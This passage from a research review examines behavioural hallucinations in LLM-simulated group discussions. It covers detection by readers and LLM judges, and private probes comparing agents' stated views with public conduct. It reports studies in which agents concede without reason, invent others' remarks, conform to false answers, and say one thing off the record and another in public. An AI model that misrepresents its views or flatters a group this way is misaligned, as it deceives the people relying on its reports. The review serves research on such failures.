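A longer window would keep the evidence available, but an agent may still fail to use it. Lin and colleagues cite work in which agents with very long inputs relied too much on the most recent text. They also warn that the usual alternative, a running summary of the conversation, can omit or distort important details. It is unknown how much any of this affects simulated discussions. Tsirmpas and colleagues chose their window for simplicity and cost, and didn't test whether a different length would change the number of errors.

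### One model playing everyone

In a human group, people with different knowledge and habits are likely to notice different mistakes. A simulated group usually consists of one model with several personas. If that model finds it natural for Robert to give way at turn 9, it will probably find nothing odd about the concession when it plays Leila at turn 10. (Shared errors of this kind also make repeated runs less informative.)

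Copies of one model tend to give the same answers. When Hao and colleagues had five copies of a small Llama model answer the 4,900 questions, the copies disagreed on only 67. Copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on 141, and copies of GPT-4o on 1,048. These copies had no personas and ran at temperature 0, which minimizes random variation, so answers in a simulated discussion should vary more.

Qian's debates are closer to a discussion because they concern opinions. When told to challenge the other side, pairs of the same model mildly disagreed in 12.0% of replies, compared with 43.7% for pairs of models from different developers. Part of this difference may arise because some models in the mixed pairs are more argumentative whoever they debate. The mixed groups changed their final answers just as rarely as the others. Using several models can thus produce more objections, but none of these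 studies tested whether those objections would correct a behavioural hallucination.

### From single comments to whole discussions

Even rare errors affect many discussions if the discussions are long enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each comment has a 3% chance of containing an unwarranted concession, independent of the other comments. The chance that a 15-comment discussion contains none is then 0.97^15, or about 0.63. About 37% of discussions would therefore contain at least one, and about 7% would contain two or more.

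Agents' errors are unlikely to be independent once they read one another's messages. Hao and colleagues took agents that had given the right answer and kept it when alone, and counted how many switched to a wrong answer after seeing the answers of four others. When three of the four agreed with the agent, 6.3% switched. The figure was 22.4% with two allies, 41.6% with one, and 68.4% with none. Some of this increase may reflect harder questions, on which agents are more divided and less certain. But if support explains even part of it, each opponent of the car ban who gives way makes the next more likely to do so.

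Suppose the chance of an unwarranted concession is 3% per comment until the first one occurs and 15% afterwards. The share of discussions with at least one is still 37%, because the chance of a first concession hasn't changed, but the share with two or more rises from 7% to 23%. Those discussions are the most likely to mislead a researcher, because several participants give way one after another and it looks as if argument has gradually persuaded the group.

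An error can also make later errors less likely, if other agents challenge an odd concession and the speaker takes it back. A researcher who knows only the error rate per comment therefore can't work out how many discussions are affected. If 3% of all comments are wrong, the share of 15-comment discussions with at least one error could be anywhere from 3%, if every comment in the affected discussions is wrong, to 45%, if no discussion has more than one error.

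## Can a reader or an automated judge spot them in a transcript?

An error rate per comment is useful only if someone can tell which comments are wrong. The obvious way is to read the transcript. Researchers have mostly tested readers on a related task, deciding whether a person or a model wrote a text. This is a version of the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human through typed conversation.

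### Telling human discussions from generated ones

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, applied the idea to whole discussions. They took real Reddit threads and had a model replace every comment, one at a time. The generated version kept the usernames, the order of replies and roughly the length of each comment, so only the text differed. The researchers chose threads from December 2023 to keep them out of the models' training data. Participants saw both versions side by side and were asked to pick the human one.

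The analysis covered 1,205 judgements from 203 people, who were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse against Llama 3 70B (56%) than against GPT-4o (66%). The models met the traditional standard for passing a Turing test, an error rate above 30%, although these readers couldn't ask questions as Turing's judge could.

Longer threads didn't reliably help readers. Length had no significant linear effect across threads of 1 to 16 comments. When the researchers compared the lengths separately, readers did significantly better with eight comments than with one. With 16, about the length of a 15-turn simulated discussion, they were close to chance, perhaps because they were tired.

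The 58 most successful readers, who got at least 80% right, relied mainly on style. Their explanations mentioned it 82.5% of the time, citing writing that was too formal or lacked humour, for example. About half mentioned content, and 19.3% mentioned a lack of personality or too much agreement, which concern behaviour. Only 1.8% mentioned a reply that didn't suit its context, the category closest to a behavioural hallucination. Nobody had asked the readers to look for such replies, so the low figure doesn't show that they were rare. Readers may also misjudge their own cues, since 14% mentioned comment length, which the researchers had tried to match.

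Both models date from 2024, and their prompts contained no personas. There is less evidence on newer models in group discussions. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 language models into anonymous chat rooms of four. After three minutes, everyone had to name the humans in the room. People could often recognise the models, but some models passed as human. The sample is small, and the participants had an advantage over someone reading a finished transcript because they could question anyone they suspected.

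Software is better at this than people. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, imitating particular users. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and generated replies. The classifier was based on BERT, an older language model that researchers often use to categorise text.

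When the models worked from a description of the user, the classifier was at least 85% accurate on replies it hadn't seen. Adding examples of the user's writing and related earlier posts made the replies harder to detect. With the best settings, accuracy for base models was mostly 75–85%. Pagan and colleagues summarise their results as 70–80%. Toxicity and emotional tone were among the most persistent differences. Generated text can therefore mislead readers in a large minority of cases and still have regular features that software can detect.

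### Human-sounding text and warranted behaviour

Neither result shows whether an agent behaved as it should. Anyone who runs a simulation already knows that a model wrote every comment. A perfect classifier would give Robert's comment at turn 9, which includes an invented remark, the same "model-written" label as his ordinary objections at turns 2 and 5.

Readers' belief that a person wrote a comment is no more informative. If Robert had written his concession in lower case, with a typo and a swear word, more readers might have believed that a person wrote it, but Leila still wouldn't have mentioned tradespeople. A stiff, overly polite comment could also contain the objection a real electrician would make.

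Pagan and colleagues found that making generated replies look more human can make their content less like what real users wrote. They measured how close each generated reply was in meaning to the real user's reply, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible. On Reddit, the settings that made replies hardest to detect lowered the median similarity from 0.25 to 0.20. The researchers then generated 20 candidate replies to each post and compared two ways of choosing one. Picking the most human-looking candidate gave a median similarity of 0.19, while picking the one closest to the real reply gave 0.36. The two methods chose the same candidate only 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

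Similarity to a single real reply is a harsh standard, because the same person could reasonably have answered in many ways. The replies were also isolated, not part of a discussion. Still, the result suggests that making simulated agents sound more human may move their replies further from what people would actually say.

Detectability matters when the feature that distinguishes generated comments is part of what the researcher is studying. For example, a simulation of online quarrels is flawed if a classifier can recognise its comments because they contain too little hostility. But this is a flaw in the dataset as a whole, and it doesn't show that any particular comment is unwarranted.

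Rossi and colleagues object to believability as a standard for research data. They observe that evaluations of generated data often test only whether the output looks human. That test suits characters in a computer game, who only have to convince the player, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about how people respond. Believable content, they argue, need not have "epistemic legitimacy", meaning a justified claim to tell us something about people. Validity depends on how the people in question behave, and a reader who finds a text believable may know very little about that.

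Readers also tend to supply reasons for what an agent does. Rossi and colleagues call this personification, the habit of looking for human intentions behind a model's output, and find it among researchers too. In a 2023 simulation of social media, Törnberg and colleagues wrote that agents were responding to posts that "trigger or upset them", although a language model can't be upset. Someone who reads Robert's concession can just as easily supply the explanation that a fair point won over a stubborn man, which makes the comment seem more natural.

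### One comment, several possible people

A reader's ability to judge a comment also depends on what they know about the person behind it. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several simulations of one volunteer from more than ten years of the volunteer's private messages. The volunteer and the simulations answered the same 60 prompts, and judges ranked the replies by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer.

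Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years put the real reply first more often than any simulated one. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile covering education, work and demographics, put some simulations first as often as the real reply, or more often. In one example, the volunteer preferred big cities because they offer more people to meet and more to see, while one simulation called the choice "a tough one" and said that both had their appeal. Only someone who knows the volunteer's opinion can tell that this answer is wrong.

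The study had one volunteer, twelve judges and a small model, so it can't give general rates. But its strangers were in much the same position as a researcher reading a simulated discussion, who has only the text and a persona of a few lines, and no friends of Robert's to consult.

*The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) uses two versions of Mara, a 30-year-old software engineer from Montana, to show how much a short profile leaves open. Both have the same education, hobbies and personality. One spent her twenties building robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia, while the other worked on cryptography in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years. If someone asks Mara about her favourite tea shop in Kyoto, an agent that has only the shared profile may describe a charming one. That answer fits the Mara who lived in Kyoto, but it reads just as well for the one who has never been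 to Asia, for whom it is false.

He and Yu turn this into a mathematical limit. Suppose *m* life histories fit the same profile, and no answer to a certain question is valid for more than one of them. An agent that sees only the profile and the question has the same chance of giving any particular answer, whichever history is supposed to be its own. Let *p*₁ be the probability that its answer is valid for the first history, *p*₂ for the second, and so on. Because no answer is valid for two histories, these probabilities can't add up to more than 1:

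*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₘ ≤ 1

Dividing by *m* shows that the agent's average chance of a valid answer is at most 1/*m*. For the two Maras it is at most 50%, however capable the model is.

A small pilot with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 used two pairs of histories and ten questions of this type. When the models had only the profile, they never gave an answer that fitted the assigned history and ruled out the other, and nearly all their answers fitted neither. When they could draw on the history, 87.5% to 100% of their answers fitted it and ruled out the other. The percentages are rough because there were so few questions, but they suggest that the models failed without the history because they lacked information rather than ability.

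The theorem concerns an agent that writes, but a reader given the same profile faces a similar problem. Suppose two real electricians match Robert's persona. One does most of his work in the suburbs and would accept a ban that exempted tradespeople. The other lost customers to an earlier parking scheme and wouldn't accept any ban. Robert's concession is faithful to the first man but not to the second. If the persona doesn't specify which of them the agent stands for, even a careful reader can't work it out from the comment.

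A longer persona would help if it included the fact that distinguishes the two men. The limit also doesn't apply to Robert's invented remark, which is false for both.

### What a judge's flag is worth

Probability theory makes this limit precise. Before reading a comment, a researcher may have some idea of how likely it is to be unwarranted. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds after reading:

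odds after = odds before × (probability of this text if the behaviour is unwarranted ÷ probability of this text if it is warranted)

If an agent that gives way for no good reason would write the same sort of comment as one that was properly persuaded, the two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1 and reading the comment doesn't change the odds. The reader's knowledge can move the ratio away from 1. For example, a researcher who knows that people like Robert almost never give way after eight comments has more reason to distrust the concession than a reader who doesn't know this.

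A judge with some ability does better than this, but often not by much. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of concessions are unwarranted, and that a judge flags 60% of the unwarranted ones and 40% of the warranted ones. Among 1,000 concessions the result is:

| | Unwarranted | Warranted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 320 | 440 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 480 | 560 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

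Of the 440 flagged concessions, 120 (about 27%) are unwarranted, and the rest are false alarms. A flag raises the probability that a concession is unwarranted from 20% to 27%. If the researcher deleted every flagged concession, 14% of the remaining ones would still be unwarranted, and the study would have lost 40% of its warranted concessions.

This judge classifies 600 of the 1,000 concessions correctly. A judge that never flagged anything would classify 800 correctly but find no errors. A judge's accuracy therefore means little without the base rate, the share of cases that are errors.

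More judges help only if they make different mistakes. If two such judges erred independently and both flagged a concession, the probability that it was hallucinated would rise to 36%. But judges who read the same transcript lack the same facts, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If the text is equally likely whether or not the concession was hallucinated, even a hundred judges would leave the probability at 20%.

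Checking a citation is far more informative. Suppose a search of the transcript catches 95% of invented remarks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If 20% of remarks are again invented, a flagged remark has a 96% chance of being invented. The search is more informative because it compares Robert's claim with the comments Leila actually wrote.

### Language models as judges

Reading thousands of transcripts is slow, so researchers often give the job to an LLM judge, a language model that scores or labels the output of other models. Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark tests agents in office software and similar settings, freeze a task just before a decision that agents tend to get wrong. Each model then chooses the next action from the same starting point. The judge identifies what makes the situation risky, then scores the action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated and explains the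 score.

In one case, an agent asks a colleague for a list of people who attended a meeting, and the colleague asks which department organised it. The agent does not have this information. A DeepSeek model answered that the engineering department had organised it, which the judge scored as a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked its user for the missing information and got the top score.

Zhang and colleagues compared three judge models with human labels on 160 samples. The judges agreed with the human labels in 76–77% of cases overall and were 79–90% accurate on hallucinated actions. When one judge was run again with more randomness, it matched its earlier scores in 82–85% of cases, so some of its errors may be due to chance. These figures don't include how often the judges wrongly flag faithful actions, so we can't calculate how likely a flagged action is to be hallucinated.

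The judges also had help that they wouldn't have in most simulated discussions. Their prompts described the type of risk to look for, and they could read the agent's written reasoning as well as its action. Zhang and colleagues kept only decisions for which the context contained enough evidence to choose correctly, which would have excluded Robert's concession.

Finding an error in a long record is harder still. For *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 693 records of agents working through questions with known answers, in 7.6 steps on average. In 443 of them, the agent reached a plausible but wrong answer. The researchers asked 13 models to find the responsible step, defined as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer.

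The best model in the main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step in 41.1% of the faulty records, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. When GPT-5 read each record one step at a time instead of all at once, its accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it processed more than three times as much text. GPT-5 was less accurate on longer records, finding the step in 40.3% of those with up to five steps and 23.9% of those with eleven or more.

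GPT-5 correctly judged whether a record contained a hallucination in 70.6% of cases. Since 64% of the records contained one, a judge that always answered "yes" would have been right in 64% of cases.

These results may understate what judges can do. Liu, Yang and colleagues removed every record on which four LLM judges fully agreed, which excluded many easy cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The task is also difficult for people. The human annotators knew the right answers and had suggestions from language models, but they initially agreed on the responsible step in only 77.9% of cases.

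In another respect, a discussion is harder to judge than the benchmark. In the benchmark, a wrong final answer shows that something went wrong earlier, and the definition of the responsible step requires a right answer to restore. A debate about a car ban has no right answer, so if Robert ends up accepting the ban, the outcome doesn't show whether any step was faulty.

How often models locate an error depends heavily on its type. Gemini 2.5 Pro located 64.4% of reasoning errors, but the five commercial models located an average of only 11.6% of tool-use errors. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that tool-use errors are harder to locate because the judge must track the software's state as well as the text. Reasoning errors were more often visible in what the agent wrote.

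The two benchmarks suggest that an LLM judge would be most useful for finding contradictions within a discussion's log, though neither tested simulated discussions. The judge could catch a participant who cites a comment nobody made, changes age, denies an earlier statement or reports a vote that the program never held. A researcher can make the task easier by asking the judge to quote the earlier comment that supports each citation. In Robert's case, the judge would have to quote a comment in which Leila mentions tradespeople. If it can't, or if it makes one up, a person can quickly confirm the error by searching the log.

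The judge has nothing to look up when it checks the concession. It can only estimate how natural it seems for Robert to give way at turn 9, which is another judgement of believability. If the judge was trained similarly to the agent, it may rate the same unwarranted agreement as natural. The researcher needs evidence from outside the transcript, such as the view the agent playing Robert gives when asked privately.

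## Do agents act on the views they report when asked separately?

A researcher can ask an agent for its view outside the discussion with a private probe, a separate call to the model that includes the agent's persona and often the conversation so far. The program stores the answer outside the shared record, so the other agents never see it and the discussion is unaffected. The researcher then checks whether the agent's conduct in the discussion fits the view it reported. If the agent playing Robert, the electrician in the car-ban example, still opposes the ban in private after conceding in public, his concession is poor evidence that anyone persuaded him.

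An agent asked separately for its view before the discussion may later change that view for good reasons. A mismatch between its reported view and its next comment is harder to justify if the agent is asked during the discussion, with the current record in the prompt, because both are then based on the same information.

### From stated preferences to conversations

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, questioned the agents before their discussion. They chose nine topics at three levels of contention. The most contentious were taxes, immigration and free healthcare, followed by electric scooters, pay for student athletes and remote work. The least contentious were preferences between spring and autumn, beaches and mountains, and Coca-Cola and Pepsi. For each topic they created 4,800 agents by combining 960 demographic profiles with five versions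 of the prompt. One version added no opinion, and the other four pushed the agent mildly or strongly for or against the topic.

Each agent rated a statement such as "Taxes help to meet the needs of society" from 1 (absolute disagreement) to 5 (absolute agreement). It also answered nine yes-or-no questions about its openness to persuasion, such as whether it often second-guesses its choices after hearing someone else's opinion. Its openness score was the number of "yes" answers.

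The researchers then paired agents with different combinations of scores and had each pair discuss the topic for up to five turns per agent. An LLM judge read at most the last three statements from each agent and scored their agreement from 1 to 5. To compare groups of conversations, the researchers used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in each group's average score. They drew 100 scores at random from the group, averaged them, and repeated this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of those averages formed the group's interval.

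In the main experiment, which used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreement fell as the agents' preferences moved apart, as it should. About 79% of pairs with identical preferences scored 4 or 5 for agreement. But pairs that had reported opposite views still averaged about 3.6, above the neutral midpoint, and hardly ever ended in open disagreement. Fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3.

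Mooney and colleagues estimate that opposed pairs should have averaged 1.8, assuming that opposed agents disagree just as often and as strongly as like-minded agents agree. People might well fail that standard, since they can hold opposite views and still look for common ground. The scarcity of scores below 3 doesn't depend on this assumption, but it does depend on the judge. The judge was told to give a 3 when both agents listed pros and cons, and it saw only the end of longer conversations, so its score could miss a sharp disagreement at the start.

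Shared dislike also produced less agreement than shared liking. Pairs of agents that both gave a statement a 5 scored 0.62 points higher for agreement, on average, than pairs that both gave it a 1. The pairs that both gave it a 1 scored about the same as pairs with preferences of 2 and 5. The researchers conclude that the agents penalise strong negative sentiment, but the judge could be partly responsible. Every conversation opened with a question about whether the statement was true, and the judge, a small model, might score a rejection of the statement as disagreement with the other speaker.

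The topic mattered too, even for pairs with the same preferences. On the most contentious topics, 11 of 15 preference pairs fell outside the interval for the mildest ones. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency, because a 2 and a 4 on immigration may reflect a deeper division than a 2 and a 4 on soft drinks.

The openness results are harder to interpret. Agreement rose with openness overall, but among pairs with opposite preferences, only 6 of 28 combinations of openness scores produced more agreement than two agents with scores of zero. The researchers treat a score of zero as stubbornness, but two of the nine questions ask whether the agent is comfortable disagreeing and whether it stands firm, and answering "yes" to either raised the score. An agent with a zero therefore said that it neither stands firm nor is easily swayed, which makes it a poor example of a stubborn person.

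The researchers repeated the tests on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In all seven, agreement fell as the gap in preferences widened and rose as openness increased. None passed the tests for symmetrical disagreement or for shared dislike. These are small models from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

The dialogues alone showed little sign of inconsistency, and human annotators generally found them natural and faithful to the agents' demographic profiles. In one, an agent playing a Midwestern man in his thirties opens by objecting that taxes take money people could spend better themselves. Four replies later it suggests that the government "enhance property taxes", and the annotator gave that reply the top mark for faithfulness. The suggestion is compatible with the man's age, region and education, and seems odd only when compared with his earlier opinion.

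### Why compare pairs?

People don't always act on the opinions they give in a questionnaire. Mooney and colleagues compare groups of pairs of agents to avoid counting this ordinary inconsistency as an error. If one opponent of taxes gives way to a supporter, the cause could be an individual quirk, but that explanation is unlikely if almost every opponent does.

Random misreporting can't explain why hardly any conversations ended in disagreement. Suppose that one agent in ten reports the opposite of the view it will go on to defend, and that these errors are independent. Among pairs that report opposite views, both reports would be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so 82% of the pairs would really be opposed. Even if every agent chose its report by tossing a coin, half of the pairs would still be opposed. Politeness could explain some of the lack of disagreement, since two opposed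 people may talk without a clash.

Even after averaging, random errors in the reported preferences make opposed and like-minded pairs look more alike than they are, which weakens the pattern the researcher is looking for. Like any comparison of groups, averaging also can't show which comments are faulty.

### Private answers that don't appear in the transcript

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, each speaking once per round. In some runs, one or three participants were instructed to argue for a particular false answer. The others had ordinary personas and no warning. After each round, every ordinary participant received a separate call containing its persona, the last five rounds and the question, and answered in one sentence. An LLM judge labelled these private answers as true, false, mixed or uncertain. It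 also labelled whether each public comment endorsed, rejected, hedged on or ignored the false answer.

When three participants pushed the false answer, the others gave it privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%, averaged over six models and three sets of questions. Without such participants, only 0.6% of agents ended on the false answer. The experiment therefore induced the error, and the rates don't show how often private and public answers differ in an ordinary simulated discussion.

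In one conversation, an agent called Grace said privately that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, when the right answer was Amsterdam. In her next public comment, she only wondered why the group had come across both answers. Agents usually did not publicly endorse a false answer they had given privately. They did so in 34% of such turns, ignored the matter in 37%, hedged in 21% and rejected the false answer in 7%. Measuring influence by counting public endorsements would therefore miss about two thirds of the affected turns.

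Agents give their private answers before and after each round but speak during it, so an agent might speak early, hear a convincing comment from someone else, and only then change its private answer. Huang and colleagues checked this by comparing the first speaker's comment in each round with that agent's private answer before the round, and the last speaker's comment with that agent's private answer after it, so that no other comment came in between. Agents with a false private answer still hedged or ignored the claim in 54–56% of turns, compared with 58% in the full data.

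The wording of the probe could also have created the gap. The original question told agents to use their knowledge and what the group had discussed, so a false answer might simply have been a summary of the discussion. The researchers put differently worded questions to the same agents, using a sample of the saved transcripts:

| What the separate call asked for | Agents giving the false answer after the last round |
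|---|---|
| An answer based on knowledge and the discussion | 58.8% |
| The answer the agent itself believes | 53.1% |
| The same, with the agent's own comments made anonymous | 53.9% |
| The answer the group settled on | 61.5% |

Asking for the agent's own answer lowered the figure by only 5.7 points on average. The effect ranged from a 15-point drop for Gemma to a slight rise for Mistral. Hiding which comments the agent had written made almost no difference, so consistency with its earlier comments doesn't explain the result. The private answers are therefore fairly robust, at least for factual questions. The measure of public views is less certain because a judge can easily miss implicit endorsements, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller than the published one.

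### The same decision before a different audience

An agent in that experiment had to answer a direct question in private but could write about anything in public. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, made the two tasks more alike. Two agents spent five rounds debating a decision, such as whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. One agent's role suited caution and the other's suited going ahead. At each turn, the agent wrote an off-the-record response, which the prompt described as confidential, and then a public one. Both responses had to start with one of the same two decisions, and the prompts for both contained the same public history.

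The researchers varied the background of one agent. In some runs, a past or future relationship meant that agent had something to lose by disagreeing with the other. In others, the relationship gave it reasons to defend its own position. They ran 750 debates with ten models and counted how often this agent's public and off-the-record decisions differed.

| Background added for the agent | Decisions that differed |
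|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| Reasons to defend its own position | 0.5% |
| Reasons to avoid disagreeing | 39.9% |

The 0.5% rate shows that extra background text doesn't by itself produce a gap. When disagreement was costly, rates for individual models varied widely around the average. The highest was 92.0%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro in debates where a past relationship made disagreement costly, compared with 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same condition. Even with no added background, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 12.0%.

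Some agents explained off the record why their public position differed from their private view. In the promotion debate, one agent wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still found the evidence for promotion insufficient. Someone reading only the public transcript would count that agent as a supporter.

However, when disagreeing could harm a future relationship, DeepSeek V3.2 took the other agent's side more often off the record (26.7% of responses) than in public (10.7%). The percentage of decisions that differ between the two settings doesn't show in which one an agent sided with the other more often, so researchers also need to check the direction of the difference.

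These gaps aren't necessarily behavioural hallucinations. An employee who depends on a sponsor might well support the sponsor's candidate in a meeting and express doubts afterwards. The instructions and surroundings of an agent playing that employee may warrant the same public support, but this support isn't evidence that the other agent's arguments were convincing.

The 2.8% rate doesn't show that a concession like Robert's usually matches what the agent would say in private. The rate comes from debates without added background, which may seem closer to Robert's situation because his prompt contains no sponsor and no career risk. But the two agents in those debates almost never took the same public position, so there were few concessions that could have differed from the private answer.

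### Agreeing with a reply and changing an answer

In Qian's debates on opinion questions, agents often voiced agreement but rarely changed their final answers. Qian also recorded each agent's answer at every turn, hidden from the other agents. In debates between two agents, the chosen option changed in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, depending on the models.

These rare changes were concentrated in exchanges where an agent had just received an objection and reported strong agreement with it. After these strong concessions, the agent changed its option in every recorded case in two of the three types of group, and in 55% of cases in groups that mixed models from different developers. When an agent kept disagreeing after an objection, it changed its option in at most 3.1% of cases. Each type of group had only 16 to 20 strong concessions, so the percentages for concessions are rough. The results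 suggest that an explicit concession to an objection is much better evidence of a changed view than friendly language in general, though still unreliable in mixed groups.

Qian also tested whether stronger opposition would change more answers. In 300 cases, Qian privately instructed one agent to argue against the other's central conclusion. The share of recipients that replied with mild disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share that changed their answer rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. The argument did lower one model's endorsement of its own earlier statement, from 6.76 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale for Qwen3.8-27B. An agent can therefore keep its answer while becoming less committed to the reasons it gave, and a probe that records only the answer would not detect this.

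In these debates the model produced its public reply and its hidden answer in the same output, so it could make one fit the other. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses a similar format, with one line for a private answer and one for the answer the group will see. Asking for both at once takes only one call and avoids any difference in timing. But the format implies that the two answers may differ, which could itself make them differ. Asking for the private answer in a separate call avoids this problem, but the model's output is then sampled again, so the answers may differ by chance.

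### Does a private answer reveal a belief?

The same model produces an agent's private answer and its public comment from slightly different prompts, so the private answer isn't necessarily what the agent really thinks. When told that its answer is confidential, the model may write what a character would plausibly confide, which is as much a part of the role as the public comment. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues therefore don't treat off-the-record responses as privileged access to beliefs. Huang and colleagues use the word "belief", but define it as the answer an agent gives from its current context.

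There is a reasonable case for speaking of models' beliefs if the word means something that helps predict behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. One area was games of Werewolf, where the questions included how likely a player was to be the werewolf and whether to vote that player out. They used some of the answers to estimate a single number between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models.

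This result counts against the view that a model's separate answers are unrelated. But Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as a noisy measurement of the underlying number, not as the belief itself. They also studied judgements about facts and didn't compare what a character says to a group with what it says in private. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a similar philosophical standard from Herrmann and Levinstein, who hold that attributing a belief requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and that a single verbal report isn't enough. Comparing probe answers with conduct mainly tests the last requirement, whether the system uses what it reports.

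Evidence on social behaviour is less encouraging. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about specific behaviours, then tested those behaviours. When the questionnaire and the test were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 for risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to go along with others), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In people, stated intentions and behaviour correlate at about 0.47. When the questionnaire and the test were in separate conversations, the relationship collapsed for sycophancy, the behaviour most relevant to Robert's concession. Giving the models personas made their questionnaire answers more consistent across conversations but didn't make their behaviour match those answers.

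An agent that gives the same opinion every time someone asks may still abandon it in a group. This caution applies most directly to questionnaires given before a discussion, as in the study by Mooney and colleagues. A probe that includes the discussion so far shares much more context with the agent's next comment and may predict it better.

Broader questionnaires predict behaviour even less well. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about their own habits, such as refusing too often or adding unnecessary disclaimers, and had 151 people rate samples of their behaviour. The average correlation between the models' reports and the human ratings was 0.09. The study measured the models' own general habits, so the figure doesn't apply to a persona's opinion on a particular policy, but it shows that a questionnaire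 can produce highly repeatable answers that are poor predictors of behaviour.

The answer format can also create or hide a gap. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed with the choices they made. Stated values matched forced choices substantially better when models could stay neutral or decline to answer while stating their values. When models had those options while choosing, the correlation fell to around zero or below, because so many choices were neutral. Mooney and colleagues' agents had to report their views as a single whole number, with 3 for unsure, but could qualify them freely in conversation. This difference in format may explain some of the agents' apparent retreat towards the middle.

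An agent can seem to hold different views in private and in public when it has only read different text before answering. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) asked agents for a private decision before they saw any comments from the group, then for a public one afterwards. They included a control with neutral comments. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right in 77.6% of cases in private, 75.2% after neutral comments and 61.2% after comments that vaguely suggested the group favoured a wrong answer. Without the control, a researcher couldn't tell whether the drop came from what the comments suggested or from having more text in the prompt.

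Finally, people also say different things in public and in private. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, summarises research on pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it because each thinks the others accept it. Students, for example, have overestimated how comfortable their peers are with heavy drinking. YS simulated such groups by assigning agents a private objection and telling them they wanted to fit in. Between 64% and 94% of the objectors, depending on the model, made neutral or supportive public statements. Much of this gap came from the prompts, but the share was still between 52% and 92% after YS removed the instruction to fit in and the claim that others agreed. In some settings, then, it would be unrealistic for agents' public and private views to match perfectly. A probe can't show how large the gap should be,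 because that depends on the people and the situation being simulated.

### Probing Robert

In the car-ban discussion, the researcher would question the agent playing Robert just before and just after turn 9. Both times, the agent should have the same persona and the same window of recent comments as in the discussion. If Robert sees only three comments when he speaks, questioning him with the full transcript would test a better-informed agent. The researcher should ask for his own view of the ban, allow him to be undecided, and ask separately what the group seems to think.

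| Before turn 9 | After turn 9 | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes the ban | Opposes the ban | The concession appears only in public |
| Opposes the ban | Accepts it | The agent's own comment may have changed its later answer |
| Accepts it | Accepts it | The change came earlier and turn 9 made it public |
| Accepts it | Opposes the ban | The answers are unstable |

If Robert opposes the ban before turn 9 and accepts it afterwards, no other participant can have persuaded him, because the only new comment is his own. Huang and colleagues observed a related pattern among agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round. Of those that publicly endorsed the false answer, 27.8% then gave it privately, compared with 1.8% of those that publicly corrected it. This doesn't prove that the public comment caused the switch, because later speakers in the round may have contributed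 and the agents that endorsed the false answer may already have been closer to changing.

One probe on each side isn't enough, because answers vary by chance. The researcher could run each probe 20 times and regenerate turn 9 20 times from the same record. If Robert opposed the ban in 18 of 20 private answers but accepted it in 12 of 20 public comments, the mismatch would be hard to attribute to chance. If he accepted it in about 12 of 20 cases both privately and publicly, his comment would fit his private view, though the agent would hardly be playing a firm opponent. Asking the question in several ways would show whether the result depends on the wording.

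The pair-level method requires many discussions. The researcher would create opponents of the ban with different backgrounds, record beforehand how strongly each opposes it, and pair them with supporters like Leila. Agents that report strong opposition should give way less often than those that report mild opposition. If both groups give way equally often, their stated views have little influence on what they do, and the transcripts can't show which arguments move firm opponents.

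A consistent agent can still be a poor simulation of an electrician. If Robert, the simulated electrician, concedes in public and reports the same change of view in private, the probe will not detect a problem, even if real electricians with his opinions would almost never have conceded.

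## How do simulated discussions differ from human ones?

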